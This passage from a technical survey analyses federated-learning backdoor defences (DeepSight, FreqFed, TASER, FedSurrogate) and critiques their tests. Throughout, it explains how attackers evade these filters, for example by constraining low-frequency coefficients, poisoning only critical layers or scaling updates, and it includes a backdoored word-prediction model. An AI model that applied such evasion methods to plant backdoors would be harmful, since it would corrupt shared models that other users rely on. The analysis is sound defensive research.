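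Rieger and colleagues tested this case on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, by giving every client data with a single label. The median fell along with all the clients' counts, so the filter flagged none of them, honest or malicious. The later stages of the defence kept the attack success rate at 0%, compared with 100% for plain averaging. Main-task accuracy was 91.9%, close to the 92.2% without an attack.

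The test leaves out the harder case, in which one honest client, such as a clinic that sees almost only one disease, trains alongside many clients with varied data. The median then stays high, and the server flags the honest client.

### Why a strong backdoor should need narrow data

Treating narrow data as evidence of an attack relies on the attacker's dilemma, in which a backdoor trained on too small a share of poisoned data does not survive clipping and averaging. Rieger and colleagues say an attacker needs at least 20% poisoned data to get past clipping, and argue that the backdoor must also be a simple task.

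A simple task involves few labels. In the word-prediction experiments, the model chose among 50,000 words, and one backdoor made it complete "pasta from astoria tastes" with "delicious". If half of a client's training data consists of this sentence, half of its labels come from the same five words. The labels in honest clients' text cover a much larger vocabulary.

A more complicated backdoor involves more labels and can get past the filter. But, like diluting the poisoned data, this weakens the backdoor, so clipping can stop it more easily.

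The weakest step is inferring a backdoor from narrow training data, because honest clients can have narrow data too, even if every strong backdoor requires it. The inference is safer for a keyboard model with a 50,000-word vocabulary than for a ten-class image classifier, where many honest clients have data from only a few classes.

### Output ratios on random inputs

The third measurement, the division difference or DDif, compares what the models predict instead of how their weights changed. Training on many examples with one label raises the model's score for that label on other inputs too. The server has no real data to test this on, so it generates 20,000 random inputs $s_m$ and feeds each of them to the client's model $W_k$ and to the global model *G*. For output neuron *i*,

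$$\text{DDif}_{k,i} = \frac{1}{20{,}000}\sum_{m=1}^{20{,}000} \frac{f(s_m; W_k)_i}{f(s_m; G)_i}$$

where $f(\cdot)_i$ is the predicted probability of class *i*. The predictions on random inputs are meaningless in themselves, but only their ratios matter here. A DDif above 1 means that the client's training made the class more likely on average, and clients with similar data should have similar DDifs.

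The simplest change that training can make to the output layer is to raise one neuron's bias by β. If the global model gave that class a probability *p*, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{1 + p\,(e^{\beta} - 1)}$$

With β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.55 when *p* is 0.1 and only 1.04 when *p* is 0.9. The average therefore depends mostly on inputs for which the global model gives the class a low probability.

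DDifs change when an attacker scales an update. Doubling the update doubles β, and the ratio at *p* = 0.1 rises from 1.55 to 2.32. Rieger and colleagues write that scaling does not affect DDifs, but their proofs cover only NEUPs, Threshold Exceedings and the cosine.

Computing DDifs took 5.7 of the 6.0 minutes that DeepSight needed to filter and average 100 word-prediction models with 20 million parameters each. The computation grows in proportion to the number of clients, but a server could run it in parallel.

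### Three clusterings and a vote

A threshold on one client's count makes mistakes near the cut-off, so DeepSight also considers how similar clients fared. It groups clients that seem to have trained on similar data, in these steps:

1. The server computes the cosine distances between the clients' changes to the output-layer biases, and runs HDBSCAN on them. (Cosine distance, like the NEUPs, ignores upscaling.)
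2. It runs HDBSCAN on the clients' lists of NEUPs.
3. It computes the DDifs three times, with different random inputs, and runs HDBSCAN on each set.
4. It turns each of these five clusterings into a table of distances, with 0 for two clients in the same cluster and 1 for two clients in different ones.
5. It averages the three DDif tables into one, and then averages that table with the other two.
6. It runs HDBSCAN once more on the merged distances to get the final clusters.
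7. It accepts all clients in a cluster if fewer than a third of them are flagged, and otherwise rejects them all.

Suppose two clients share a cluster by cosine, by NEUP and in two of the three DDif runs. Their distances are 0, 0 and 1/3, so the merged distance is 1/9. Two clients that share a cluster only by cosine have a merged distance of 2/3. An attacker who fools one measurement can change the merged distance by at most a third.

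The vote can keep an honest client that the count has wrongly flagged. In a cluster of nine clients, the server accepts all nine if two are flagged, because 22% is less than a third, but rejects all nine if three are flagged. Rieger and colleagues chose a threshold below one half because the count is more likely to miss a malicious client than to flag an honest one. However, if five flagged attackers land in a cluster with ten honest clients, this low threshold also excludes all ten honest updates for that round.

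Unlike *FLAME*, DeepSight can accept several clusters, so clients with different kinds of data do not have to belong to one majority group. It then clips the accepted updates to the median length of all updates and averages them. In the last round of training, the server instead averages each cluster separately and sends each client its own cluster's model. Rejected clients therefore also receive a model, and an undetected backdoor should reach only the attackers' own cluster, provided the clustering has separated the attackers from everyone else.

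### Limits in the original tests

Most of DeepSight's stress tests used a model that detects attacks in the network traffic of household devices. The backdoor made the model treat traffic from Mirai, malware that takes over such devices, as normal. With 25 malicious clients and a poisoned-data share of 5%, the filter caught none of them. At both 8% and 10%, it missed 6 of the 25. In another test at 10% on the same type of device, it caught every malicious client, so results in this range vary with the set-up. The attack success rate was 0% throughout because clipping stopped the attacks that the filter missed.

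Rieger and colleagues made the backdoor more complex by including several phases of Mirai's activity at once. The table shows the attack success rate after ten rounds, averaged over nine device types, with a poisoned-data share of 65%.

| Defence | 1 phase | 2 phases | 3 phases | 4 phases | 13 phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 80.3% | 48.2% | 41.7% | 43.9% |
| Clipping only | 87.5% | 56.2% | 31.2% | 13.9% | 11.5% |
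| Filter only | 0.0% | 7.4% | 41.5% | 30.4% | 42.9% |
| Both | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

These results are the best evidence for the claimed trade-off. The filter completely stops the simplest backdoor but barely affects the most complex one, while clipping works better as complexity grows. At three phases, each defence alone leaves a success rate above 30%, but together they reduce it to 0.6%. This may be because the filter worked on some devices and clipping on others, which an average over nine devices would not show.

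Attackers who know the defence can also try to evade its measurements. In one test, the malicious clients left the output layer unchanged during training, which should remove the signal that NEUPs and Threshold Exceedings measure. The attack failed because the clients could not train the backdoor into even their own models, however long they trained. This shows that the evasion is hard for that traffic model, but it is little evidence of whether DeepSight would detect such an attacker who succeeded, for example on an image model whose earlier layers can learn the backdoor more easily.

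In another test, the attackers added a penalty to their training that pulled their DDifs towards those of honest clients. Rieger and colleagues gave them the real honest models to imitate. The penalty misled the DDif clustering, but the other measurements compensated and the attack failed. Adding random noise to the poisoned updates to confuse the clustering did not help the attackers either.

In another test, the attacker tried to exploit the vote. Of 200 clients, 80 were malicious, and their poisoned-data shares rose gradually from 5% to 20% to connect the honest cluster to the poisoned one. The server accepted 19 of the malicious clients, all with very low shares, and rejected the rest. It accepted every honest client, and the attack success rate was 0%.

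Most of these tests lasted 10 to 20 rounds. The main exception was a 150-round attack with rare images. An attacker who can take part for hundreds of rounds has less need for a strong backdoor in any one update, so the trade-off may be weaker.

### Independent tests

Dao and colleagues attacked a converged model for 300 rounds. Malicious clients made up 10% of all clients and poisoned 20 of every 64 training examples (31%), more than the 20% that Rieger and colleagues considered necessary. The server sampled 10 clients per round for CIFAR-10 and 30 for FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters in 62 classes. The FEMNIST detection rates cover 100 rounds. The A3FL and IBA attacks optimise the trigger against the current global model.

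| Attack | CIFAR-10, malicious clients rejected | CIFAR-10, attack success rate with DeepSight | CIFAR-10, attack success rate with plain averaging | FEMNIST, malicious clients rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 10.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% | 93.7% |
| Split trigger | 16.6% | 24.3% | 37.8% | 93.7% |
| Rare inputs | 7.7% | 49.7% | 46.6% | 56.7% |
| A3FL | 2.7% | 96.9% | 96.9% | 93.7% |
| IBA | 1.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 31.4% |

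The CIFAR-10 results contradict the trade-off. The poisoned-data share was high enough for the filter to work, but the filter caught few attackers, and clipping did not stop the backdoors that got through. With the fixed trigger, only 6.7% of the clients DeepSight rejected were malicious. About one in seven clients in those rounds was malicious, so random rejection would have been more precise. These figures imply that DeepSight rejected about a quarter of the honest clients, more than twice its rate for malicious ones. It also rejected 25.6% of clients in rounds with no attackers.

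Poisoning may have made some malicious clients' training data look more varied. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, many CIFAR-10 clients hold mainly a few classes. Relabelling a third of such a client's images as the target class adds a label to its data, which can raise its Threshold Exceedings instead of lowering them.

The number of classes probably explains part of the difference from FEMNIST. When one label dominates and the rest of the error is evenly spread, the largest energy is *P* − 1 times each of the others, while the threshold is a ratio of only $\sqrt{P}$ (or 10, if that is smaller). A dominant label therefore stands out much more with 62 classes, where the ratio is 61 and the threshold 7.9, than with ten, where they are 9 and 3.2. Even on FEMNIST, 42% of the clients that DeepSight rejected under the fixed trigger were honest.

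Optimised triggers undermine the argument for narrow data more directly. Dao and colleagues found that such a trigger could reach an attack success rate of 60% on CIFAR-10 before any malicious client had poisoned its training. These triggers exploit features the model already associates with the target class, so the attacker needs to change the model less. A backdoor's gradients also shrink once the global model has learned it, which leaves less for the NEUPs to measure during a long attack.

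Poor results for DeepSight can also come from faulty code. Dao and colleagues report that the published code for 3DFed, an attack designed to evade several defences, miscalculates the cluster distances in its version of DeepSight, which makes detection much worse. Claims that 3DFed defeats DeepSight therefore need checking against a corrected version.

DeepSight looks better against data poisoning on handwritten digits in the 2025 benchmark of 17 defences by Zhang, Liu and colleagues. Averaged over the attacks and settings, the attack success rate was 35.7% with DeepSight, 76.7% with plain averaging and 22.2% with *FLAME*. DeepSight's main-task accuracy of 96.1% was level with the best of the 17.

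DeepSight did much worse against untargeted attacks. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data, with each client sending a single gradient, its mean accuracy was 23.6%, compared with 51.1% for plain averaging. Zhang, Liu and colleagues blame settings that do not adapt to the dataset. DeepSight's measurements are also poorly suited to detecting such attacks. Flipping an update's sign leaves its NEUPs unchanged, and a purely random update gives all output neurons similar energies, so its Threshold Exceedings match those of a client with very varied data.

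In *BackDFL*, Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026) tested DeepSight in networks without a central server, where each client filters the models it receives from its neighbours. In their main experiments, three of the 20 clients were malicious and poisoned a quarter of their data between rounds 30 and 60. On IID CIFAR-10 data, the highest attack success rate at any honest client was 15.5% for Neurotoxin, 22.1% for A3FL and 67.7% for IBA. The IBA rate was the lowest among the 13 defences, none of which stopped that attack. The A3FL rate is far below the 96.9% that Dao and colleagues measured, but their attack lasted ten times as long.

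DeepSight also lowered accuracy. On IID CIFAR-10, its least accurate honest client reached about 81%, the lowest result of all 13 defences under each of the three attacks, while the best defences reached about 85%. Its attack success rate averaged 45% across all attacks and datasets, and Bouchiha and colleagues call this the weakest trade-off of any defence they tested. Part of the problem is specific to networks without a server, where each client sees only a few neighbours. Once a client's own model has absorbed the backdoor, poisoned models no longer look unusual beside it.

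## Low-frequency DCT coefficients in FreqFed

DeepSight draws most of its evidence from the output layer, while *FreqFed* (Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2023) returns to using the whole model. The server treats each client's weights as a signal, splits it into low and high frequencies, and compares clients only on the low ones.

### The discrete cosine transform

The DCT rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of cosine waves. For a list $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$, the coefficient of frequency *k* is

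$$X_k = a_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi(2n+1)k}{2N}\right), \qquad a_0 = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}}, \quad a_k = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}} \text{ for } k > 0$$

Each coefficient measures how strongly the list resembles one wave. The wave of frequency 0 is flat, so $X_0$ is proportional to the list's average. The wave of frequency 1 falls once from start to end, and waves of higher frequency rise and fall more often. Image compression uses these coefficients because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a few slow waves can describe most of a photograph.

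The table applies the DCT to three possible changes in four weights. Each coefficient is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the change and the wave. For the change (1, 1, 0, 0) and frequency 1, this gives 0.65 + 0.27 = 0.92.

| Frequency | Wave | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65) | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0 |
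| 2 | (0.50, −0.50, −0.50, 0.50) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | (0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27) | −0.38 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Energy in frequencies 0 and 1 | | 93% | 7% | 50% |

A coefficient's energy is its square. The two lowest frequencies hold 93% of the energy when two neighbouring weights move together and 7% when they move in opposite directions.

For a matrix, the server applies the DCT to every row and then to every column of the result. The coefficient in position (*i*, *j*) measures the strength of a pattern that varies with frequency *i* down the matrix and *j* across it.

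### FreqFed's algorithm

In each round the server carries out these steps:

1. It collects the clients' trained models and arranges each model's weights in a square matrix.
2. It applies the two-dimensional DCT to each matrix.
3. It keeps the coefficients for which *i* + *j* is at most half the matrix's side, and discards the rest.
4. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients on the coefficients it kept.
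5. It runs HDBSCAN on these distances.
6. It averages the models in the largest cluster with equal weight and rejects all the others.

The last step uses the original models, so the transform affects only which clients the server accepts. Unlike *FLAME*, FreqFed does not clip the accepted models or add noise, so a scaled malicious model that gets into the largest cluster keeps its full influence.

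FreqFed applies the DCT to each client's trained weights, not to their difference from the global model, although Fereidooni and colleagues speak of "model updates". Because the DCT is linear, each client's coefficients are the sum of the global model's coefficients and those of the client's own update. The cosine distances between clients therefore depend on the lengths of their updates as well as the directions, as with other cosines between whole models.

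*FreqFed* also doesn't explain how layers of different shapes fit into one square matrix. *ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025), a later defence from an overlapping group of researchers, puts all of a client's weights into a single square matrix. The 11 million weights of ResNet18 need a matrix of 3,317 by 3,317. Each row holds 3,317 consecutive weights and can begin or end partway through a neuron's weights. The last layer of a ten-class model takes up about a row and a half.

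### The transform preserves distances, the cut does not

The waves in the table all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The DCT therefore describes the same list along different axes, and preserves every length, distance and angle. If the server kept all the coefficients, HDBSCAN would receive exactly the distances it would get from the untransformed weights. (Fereidooni and colleagues print a formula with different scaling, which would almost erase patterns that are constant along a row or column. This is probably a misprint, since those patterns include the lowest frequencies.)

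In *TASER*, Huang and Yang (2026) conclude from this property that FreqFed brings no significant improvement over *FLAME*, which clusters clients without a transform. They overlook that FreqFed drops the high-frequency coefficients, which can change the distances between clients. For example, two clients with updates (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) have a cosine distance of 1 because the updates are at right angles. If the server keeps only frequencies 0 and 1, the updates become (1, 0.92) and (0, 0.38), and the distance falls to 0.32.

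Any gain or loss in detection comes from the discarded coefficients. The rule *i* + *j* ≤ half the side keeps a triangle in one corner of the matrix, which contains about one eighth of the coefficients, or 1.38 million for ResNet18. By the √(k/d) test, assuming equal noise, discarding the rest helps only if the triangle holds more than 35% of the attacker's squared shift. If the shift is unrelated to how the weights are arranged, the triangle will hold about 12.5% of the squared shift, and a signal of three standard deviations will shrink to about one. When honest clients' noise scales differ enough, the threshold drops to about 12.5%, so detection of an unrelated shift would stay roughly the same.

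Fereidooni and colleagues compare FreqFed only with complete rival defences, which differ from it in several ways at once, so the results don't isolate the effect of using low-frequency coefficients. A more informative experiment would run the same clustering on all the coefficients, on the low-frequency triangle, and on a random eighth of the weights.

### What "low frequency" means when neurons have no order

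Neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order, unlike pixels in a photograph. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function the same but changes the DCT coefficients. In the table, swapping the second and fourth neurons turns the change (1, 1, 0, 0) into (1, 0, 0, 1), and the energy in the two lowest frequencies drops from 93% to 50%.

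Reordering also changes the distances the server uses to cluster clients. If the same two neurons trade places in both clients compared above, the clients' changes become (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, −1). The cosine distance on frequencies 0 and 1 is then 1 instead of 0.32, although both clients' models compute the same function as before.

All clients start each round from the same global model, so their neurons are in the same order and the server can compare their coefficients directly. But that order comes from the model's random initialisation. A different initialisation would have ordered the neurons differently, and keeping only the low-frequency coefficients would have discarded different information.

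When a client changes a single weight, the low-frequency triangle keeps 12.5% of the change's energy on average, but 41% if the weight is in a corner of the matrix. If the server fills the matrix in storage order, it therefore gives extra emphasis to the model's very first and last weights, for a reason unrelated to attacks.

The arrangement of the weights is partly meaningful, though, and this is the best case for FreqFed. Software commonly stores all the weights that enter one neuron side by side. If the features feeding that neuron are never negative, as in ResNet18's last layer, a training example pushes all of those weights the same way. This produces a run of several hundred changes with the same sign, and reordering the earlier neurons doesn't alter the run's average. A uniform run varies slowly along a row and abruptly between rows, so the triangle typically keeps about half of the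 run's energy, which is above the 35% bar. But honest training also produces such runs, so the triangle keeps more of the variation among honest clients too.

### The reasons for keeping low frequencies

Fereidooni and colleagues give two reasons for using the low-frequency coefficients. One is energy compaction, meaning that most of the energy in a model's weights lies in those coefficients. The research they cite for this includes work on compressing convolutional networks, where the order of the weights is partly meaningful because each filter is a small grid applied to neighbouring pixels.

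Even if compaction holds for a whole model, it mostly describes the global model, which all clients share and which cancels when the server compares their models. Clients differ in their updates, and the paper contains no measurement of where the energy of honest or malicious updates lies. Compaction is useful for compression, and *FedFT* (2024), for instance, uses the DCT to shrink the models that clients exchange by dropping the less significant coefficients. But a detector needs the coefficients in which malicious clients differ from honest ones, and these may be small.

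The other reason is that neural networks learn low frequencies before higher ones. In that research, frequency means how quickly a network's output varies as its input changes. Reordering the hidden neurons changes the DCT of the weights but not the function the network computes, so the finding doesn't support comparing clients on slow variations along a list of weights. *ProtegoFed* (2026) summarises related research in which backdoors tended to be low-frequency and networks learned them quickly, but this also concerns the function a network computes.

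Fereidooni and colleagues also conflate the two meanings of "low frequency" in a speaker-recognition test. Because the trigger is a low-frequency sound, they expect the poisoned model's weights to differ at low frequencies. But nothing in the DCT of the weights connects a weight's position with the pitch of a sound. FreqFed stopped the attack, which is evidence that the detector works but not that this explanation is correct.

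### The original tests and the adaptive attacks

In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, 30% of the clients were malicious and poisoned half their data. Across six attacks, FreqFed brought the attack success rate to within half a percentage point of the rate without an attack. In their conference slides on *FreqFed*, Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024) report that the detector caught every malicious client and accepted every honest one in all the image, text, audio and graph tests they list.

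In these image tests, each client's data were spread fairly evenly across classes. Fereidooni and colleagues set an "IID rate", the share of a client's examples drawn from all classes, and took the rest from one favoured class. At the rate of 0.9 used in the main tests, the favoured class made up only 19% of a client's data. The detector also worked at a rate of 0, a much harder test in which each client holds a single class.

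They then tried several attackers who knew the defence.

Fereidooni and colleagues tested FreqFed against attackers who used the constrain-and-scale method, with a penalty on the cosine distance between the low-frequency coefficients of the poisoned model and those of an honest one. The attack success rate was 0% on CIFAR-10, even when the attackers knew the honest clients' models, but the penalty may have been too weak. Cosine distances between whole models are about 0.0001 in the example from the section on cosine distance. With the attackers' weight of 0.3, a penalty on a distance that small would add 0.00003 to the training loss, too little to steer the training. The paper reports results for only one setting of this weight. A second test gives better evidence because the attack tunes its constraints automatically instead of depending on one fixed weight. Its reported success rate was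 also 0%, with the share of poisoned clients ranging from 10% to 49%.

To move the backdoor into high frequencies, the attackers replaced the low-frequency coefficients of the poisoned model with honest ones after each pass over their data, inverted the DCT and continued training. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 0% even without a defence, so the backdoor's failure against FreqFed is not evidence of detection. There is weak evidence of detection on handwritten digits, where the attack lowered main-task accuracy from 96.8% to 83.9% without a defence and FreqFed restored it to 96.6%.

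Fereidooni and colleagues argue that such an attack would be visible anyway, because the inverse DCT relies on approximations that disturb the low frequencies again. But the inverse is exact up to rounding, and in 32-bit arithmetic the relative error is around one part in a million, far smaller than the differences between honest clients. If the submitted models did differ at low frequencies, this was more likely because the attackers kept training after their last replacement.

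A better attack would leave the low-frequency coefficients unchanged. At every training step, the attacker can transform the gradient, set its low-frequency coefficients to zero, transform it back and apply it. If the attacker starts from an honestly trained model, the poisoned model keeps that model's low-frequency coefficients, and FreqFed can't distinguish the two. Whether a backdoor can be strong under this restriction is an open question. The attacker would still control seven eighths of the coefficients, but the failed experiment suggests that the restriction may weaken the backdoor.

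FreqFed clusters clients with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups, so Fereidooni and colleagues tested it against attackers who all submitted the same model, or copies with slight noise. This attack succeeds if the honest clients split into several clusters that are each smaller than the malicious one. To make such a split likely, they gave each client a single class of CIFAR-10. With 49 malicious clients out of 100, for example, the 51 honest ones could break into ten groups of about five. With FreqFed, the attack success rate was 0% at every poisoned-client share from 10% to 49%, compared with 60.6% to 100% without a defence.

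*FreqFed* suggests that honest clients stayed together because they all strengthen the same objective, so their updates move in a similar direction. This is hard to reconcile with the finding in *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* that honest updates are almost orthogonal on average. It also fits poorly with the tests by Jebreel and colleagues, in which clients that each held a single digit formed groups by digit, though those tests compared only the output layer. FreqFed's result is encouraging, but without a convincing explanation it is hard to predict whether it will carry over to other models.

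Like other detectors that accept the largest cluster, FreqFed requires that fewer than half the clients be malicious. The published algorithm accepts the largest cluster whatever its size. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes CLIP-Fed, which follows FreqFed and *FLAME* in assuming an honest majority and sets the minimum cluster size at half the clients. This prevents the server from accepting a small, dense group, but if the honest clients split into smaller clusters, the server may find no acceptable cluster. CLIP-Fed also cleans the averaged model afterwards, on the assumption that some malicious models will pass the filter.

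### Independent tests with long attacks

*TrojanDam* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested FreqFed under conditions more favourable to the attacker. Ten of 100 clients took part in each round, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9. The attack started at round 430, when the CIFAR-10 model was about 78% accurate, and lasted 600 rounds in most tests. The table gives the attack success rate at the end. Its first row averages 14 combinations of backdoor and training method, including two that optimise the trigger.

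| Malicious clients and attack | Clipping only | *FLAME* | FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client, average of 14 attacks | 77.5% | 78.0% | 70.9% |
| 20% of clients, Neurotoxin | 87.1% | 91.8% | 50.9% |
| 30% of clients, Neurotoxin | 87.8% | 93.3% | 15.6% |
| 40% of clients, Neurotoxin | 89.0% | 88.3% | 12.9% |
| 40% of clients, split trigger | 96.8% | 99.1% | 92.0% |

FreqFed helped little against a single attacker, and in four of the 14 cases the attack did better than with clipping alone. The detector worked better when there were more Neurotoxin attackers. As with FoolsGold, this may be because these attackers all change the same weights.

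The comparison with *FLAME* comes closest to testing the effect of discarding high-frequency coefficients. Both methods cluster clients by cosine distance, but FreqFed did better in 10 of the 14 single-attacker cases and in every test with several attackers. The DCT alone can't explain the difference because it preserves distances. Discarding the high-frequency coefficients might explain it, but the two defences also differ in which cluster they accept and what they do after clustering, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

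With the split trigger, FreqFed at first caught more than 90% of the malicious updates. The few that got through still raised the attack success rate to about 40% by round 600. As the global model learned the backdoor, poisoned updates became harder to tell from honest ones, detection fell below 80%, and the success rate passed 90%. Detection was reported as near-perfect in the original tests, so this feedback would not have started there.

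FreqFed's results also varied sharply between models. Dai and colleagues used Neurotoxin and a single malicious client to plant a backdoor that reacts to cars in front of striped walls. Against FreqFed, it succeeded 77.3% of the time in their main CIFAR-10 tests, 53.6% of the time on VGG16, and never on ResNet34. Networks differ in their layers and matrix size, so the cut keeps a different selection of weights for each. That could explain the variation, although the tests also differed in length and some networks may be easier to poison. On handwritten characters, another backdoor succeeded 100% of the time against FreqFed.

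The attack's success against FreqFed also depends on the attacker's learning rate, since a low rate produces updates that stay closer to the honest ones. In the default setting, raising the rate from 0.01 to 0.04 lowered the attack success rate from 71.6% to 55.3%. With more uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5), raising the rate did not help the detector, and the attack success rate was between 75% and 82%.

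### Later uses of the frequency domain

Anusuya and Renuka (2026), in *An Approach Utilizing Frequency Analysis to Counteract Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, keep each client's five largest DCT coefficients instead of the lowest-frequency ones, which drastically shortens the representation. But the largest coefficients can belong to different frequencies in different clients, so the same position in two clients' lists may not refer to the same frequency. Their experiment had 11 clients training on handwritten digits. The malicious clients' models were only 60% to 64% accurate, compared with over 97% for the honest ones, so they should have been easy to detect. K-means still missed attackers when there were three of them. Two outlier detectors, a one-class support vector machine and an isolation forest, found them.

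Sheybani and colleagues apply the idea to split learning, in which each client runs only the first and last layers of a network and a server runs those in between. Clients train one after another, so there are no simultaneous updates to cluster. Instead, each client scores the most recent checkpoints by transforming their updates, keeping the low frequencies and summing their absolute values. It drops the checkpoint with the highest score and continues from the one with the lowest. Cryptographic proofs let the others verify the calculation. Unlike FreqFed, this method transforms updates rather than whole models, and it needs only one honest starting model rather than an honest majority. The attack success rate stayed below 6%.

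The score measures the size of the low-frequency change, so it penalises an honest client whose unusual data require a large change and favours an attacker who makes only small changes. The newest checkpoint's score is also multiplied by 0.7 to keep training from stalling. A poisoned checkpoint can therefore score up to 43% higher (worse) than the best alternative and still become the starting point for the next client.

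*ProtegoFed* uses frequency analysis during federated training to filter out poisoned examples scattered through clients' own data. It draws on GraCeFul, which takes the gradient each training example produces in a language model's output layer, transforms it to the frequency domain, and clusters the results to filter out the poisoned examples.

Huang and Yang dispute FreqFed's focus on low frequencies. They tracked which frequencies carried the most energy for 50 honest and 50 malicious clients over 400 rounds. Ordinary backdoors spread their energy widely, while attacks designed to resemble honest training concentrated it in the middle frequencies. They argue that these attackers have to match honest updates at low frequencies and avoid conspicuous disturbances at high ones. If this holds generally, FreqFed discards much of the evidence against the most careful attackers by keeping only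 the low-frequency coefficients.

Their own defence, TASER, was designed for swarms of drones that train without a central server, and it does not try to identify malicious clients. Each drone computes the DCT $\hat g_b$ of its gradient on every batch *b* of its clean data, and scores each frequency by

$$\sum_b \hat g_b^{\,2} + \Big|\sum_b \hat g_b\Big|$$

The drone requests only the highest-scoring frequencies from its neighbours, on the theory that a backdoor relies on frequencies the main task doesn't need. Huang and Yang report attack success rates below 20% and an accuracy loss under 5%.

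TASER's middle frequencies have no direct counterpart in FreqFed's matrix. TASER transforms the gradient as one long list, in which a slow wave changes little over thousands of neighbouring weights. In a matrix 3,317 weights wide, two weights 3,317 places apart in the list sit one directly above the other. A pattern that repeats every 3,317 weights varies quickly along the list but is constant down each column of the matrix, so which frequencies count as low depends on how a detector's designers arranged the weights.

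## Choosing informative layers and combining several features

FreqFed keeps the same eighth of the coefficients in every round, and the last-layer methods always examine the same layer. An attacker who knows the choice can put the backdoor elsewhere. Several newer detectors therefore search for the informative layers in each round, measure each update in many ways, or test how the clients' models behave.

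### Backdoor-critical layers

In 2024 Zhuang and colleagues reported that a small number of "backdoor-critical" layers account for most of a backdoor's effect. An attacker can find these layers by swapping layers between a clean and a poisoned copy of the model and checking which swaps change the attack success rate. The attacker then poisons only those layers and submits honest weights for the rest.

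According to the √(k/d) test, a server can distinguish the attacker much more clearly if it keeps exactly those layers, but it cannot detect the attacker if it keeps only other layers.

### How FedSurrogate picks its layers

FedSurrogate, the defence by Abacha and colleagues, clusters clients on the five layers in which they disagree most. To measure the disagreement in layer ℓ, the server averages the cosine distance *c* over all pairs of the *N* clients:

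$$d_\ell = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} c(\Delta_i^\ell, \Delta_j^\ell)$$

Here $\Delta_i^\ell$ is the part of client *i*'s update for layer ℓ. The server divides each average by the median over all layers and ranks the layers by the result. The reasoning is that only attackers push the critical layers towards the backdoor.

Whether the server can find attacked layers by their average pairwise distance depends on how closely honest clients agree. Twenty clients form 190 pairs. If four clients are malicious, 120 pairs contain only honest clients, 64 are mixed and 6 contain only malicious clients. Suppose honest clients are 0.3 apart in some layer, while attackers are 1 apart from honest clients but only 0.1 from each other. The average is then 0.53, well above the 0.3 of an untouched layer, so the server selects the attacked layer.

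Now suppose that honest updates are at right angles to each other, as they often are after several steps of training on different data. Honest and mixed pairs then both have a distance of 1, and only the six malicious pairs are close. The average distance is 0.97, slightly below the 1 of an untouched layer, so the server ranks the poisoned layer below the untouched ones. Honest clients with non-IID data can also raise a layer's score without any attack, particularly the last layer's.

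### Rescuing honest clients and replacing layers

After clustering the clients on the chosen layers, the server checks them again with an alignment score. It computes this score on a fixed set of middle and deep layers, so that it can average a client's scores over many rounds. With $g_j$ for the client's update on those layers and $g^*$ for the average update, the score simplifies to

$$\hat s_j = \frac{(g_j - g^*)\cdot g^*}{\|g_j - g^*\|\,\|g^*\|}$$

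Abacha and colleagues write that this score is high for honest clients and low for attackers, but their algorithm moves clients with unusually high scores into the suspect group and suspects with low scores out of it.

Either reading can be right, depending on how similar the honest updates are. Suppose 4 of 20 clients are malicious, all updates have length 1, and the malicious updates are identical to each other and at right angles to the honest ones. If the honest updates are also at right angles to each other, the attackers dominate the average and score 0.51, while honest clients score −0.11, as the algorithm requires. If the honest updates all point the same way, honest clients score 0.51 and attackers −0.51, so the algorithm would treat the attackers as honest.

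The server rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and readmits a suspect if its average score is no higher than both 0.4 and the median of all suspects. The median limits readmission to about half of the suspects, and the cap of 0.4 prevents the server from readmitting half of a group that consists entirely of attackers. In a test on CIFAR-10, the false positive rate fell from 24.7% with a cap of 0.1 to about 15% with 0.3 and 3.7% with 0.4. At 0.5, the server began to miss attackers.

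For each client that remains a suspect, the server finds the most similar accepted client and copies that client's five critical layers into the suspect's model. The repaired model then gets a weight of 0.3 in the average, compared with 0.7 for rescued clients and 1 for the rest. This keeps what an honest suspect learned in its other layers, along with anything an attacker put there. With four repaired models among 20, each has a 1.7% share of the average. Because the published algorithm does not clip updates, an attacker who scales an update by about 57 could control all the layers that the server did not replace.

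In the main tests, 4 of 20 clients were malicious, the Dirichlet parameter was 0.5 and the poisoned-data share was 30%. FedSurrogate caught at least 98.8% of malicious clients on every dataset. Its false positive rate was 1.1–1.2% on handwritten digits and clothing images, 5.2–9.1% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3–7.9% on CIFAR-100. The rate for *FLAME* was about 32% on all four datasets.

The rate rose to 16.4% on CIFAR-10 when the attackers poisoned only the backdoor-critical layers, even though this is the attack that should suit the defence best. The attack success rate was still 1.1%. FedSurrogate also needs well over half of the clients to be honest. The attack success rate stayed below 1.6% with up to 35% of clients malicious, but rose to 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%.

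In the CIFAR-10 ablation, the rescue stage produced the largest gain in main-task accuracy, 1.56 percentage points. This shows that readmitting honest clients helps, but not that the five selected layers separate attackers better than the whole update or the last layer would.

### Inspecting every layer and counting votes

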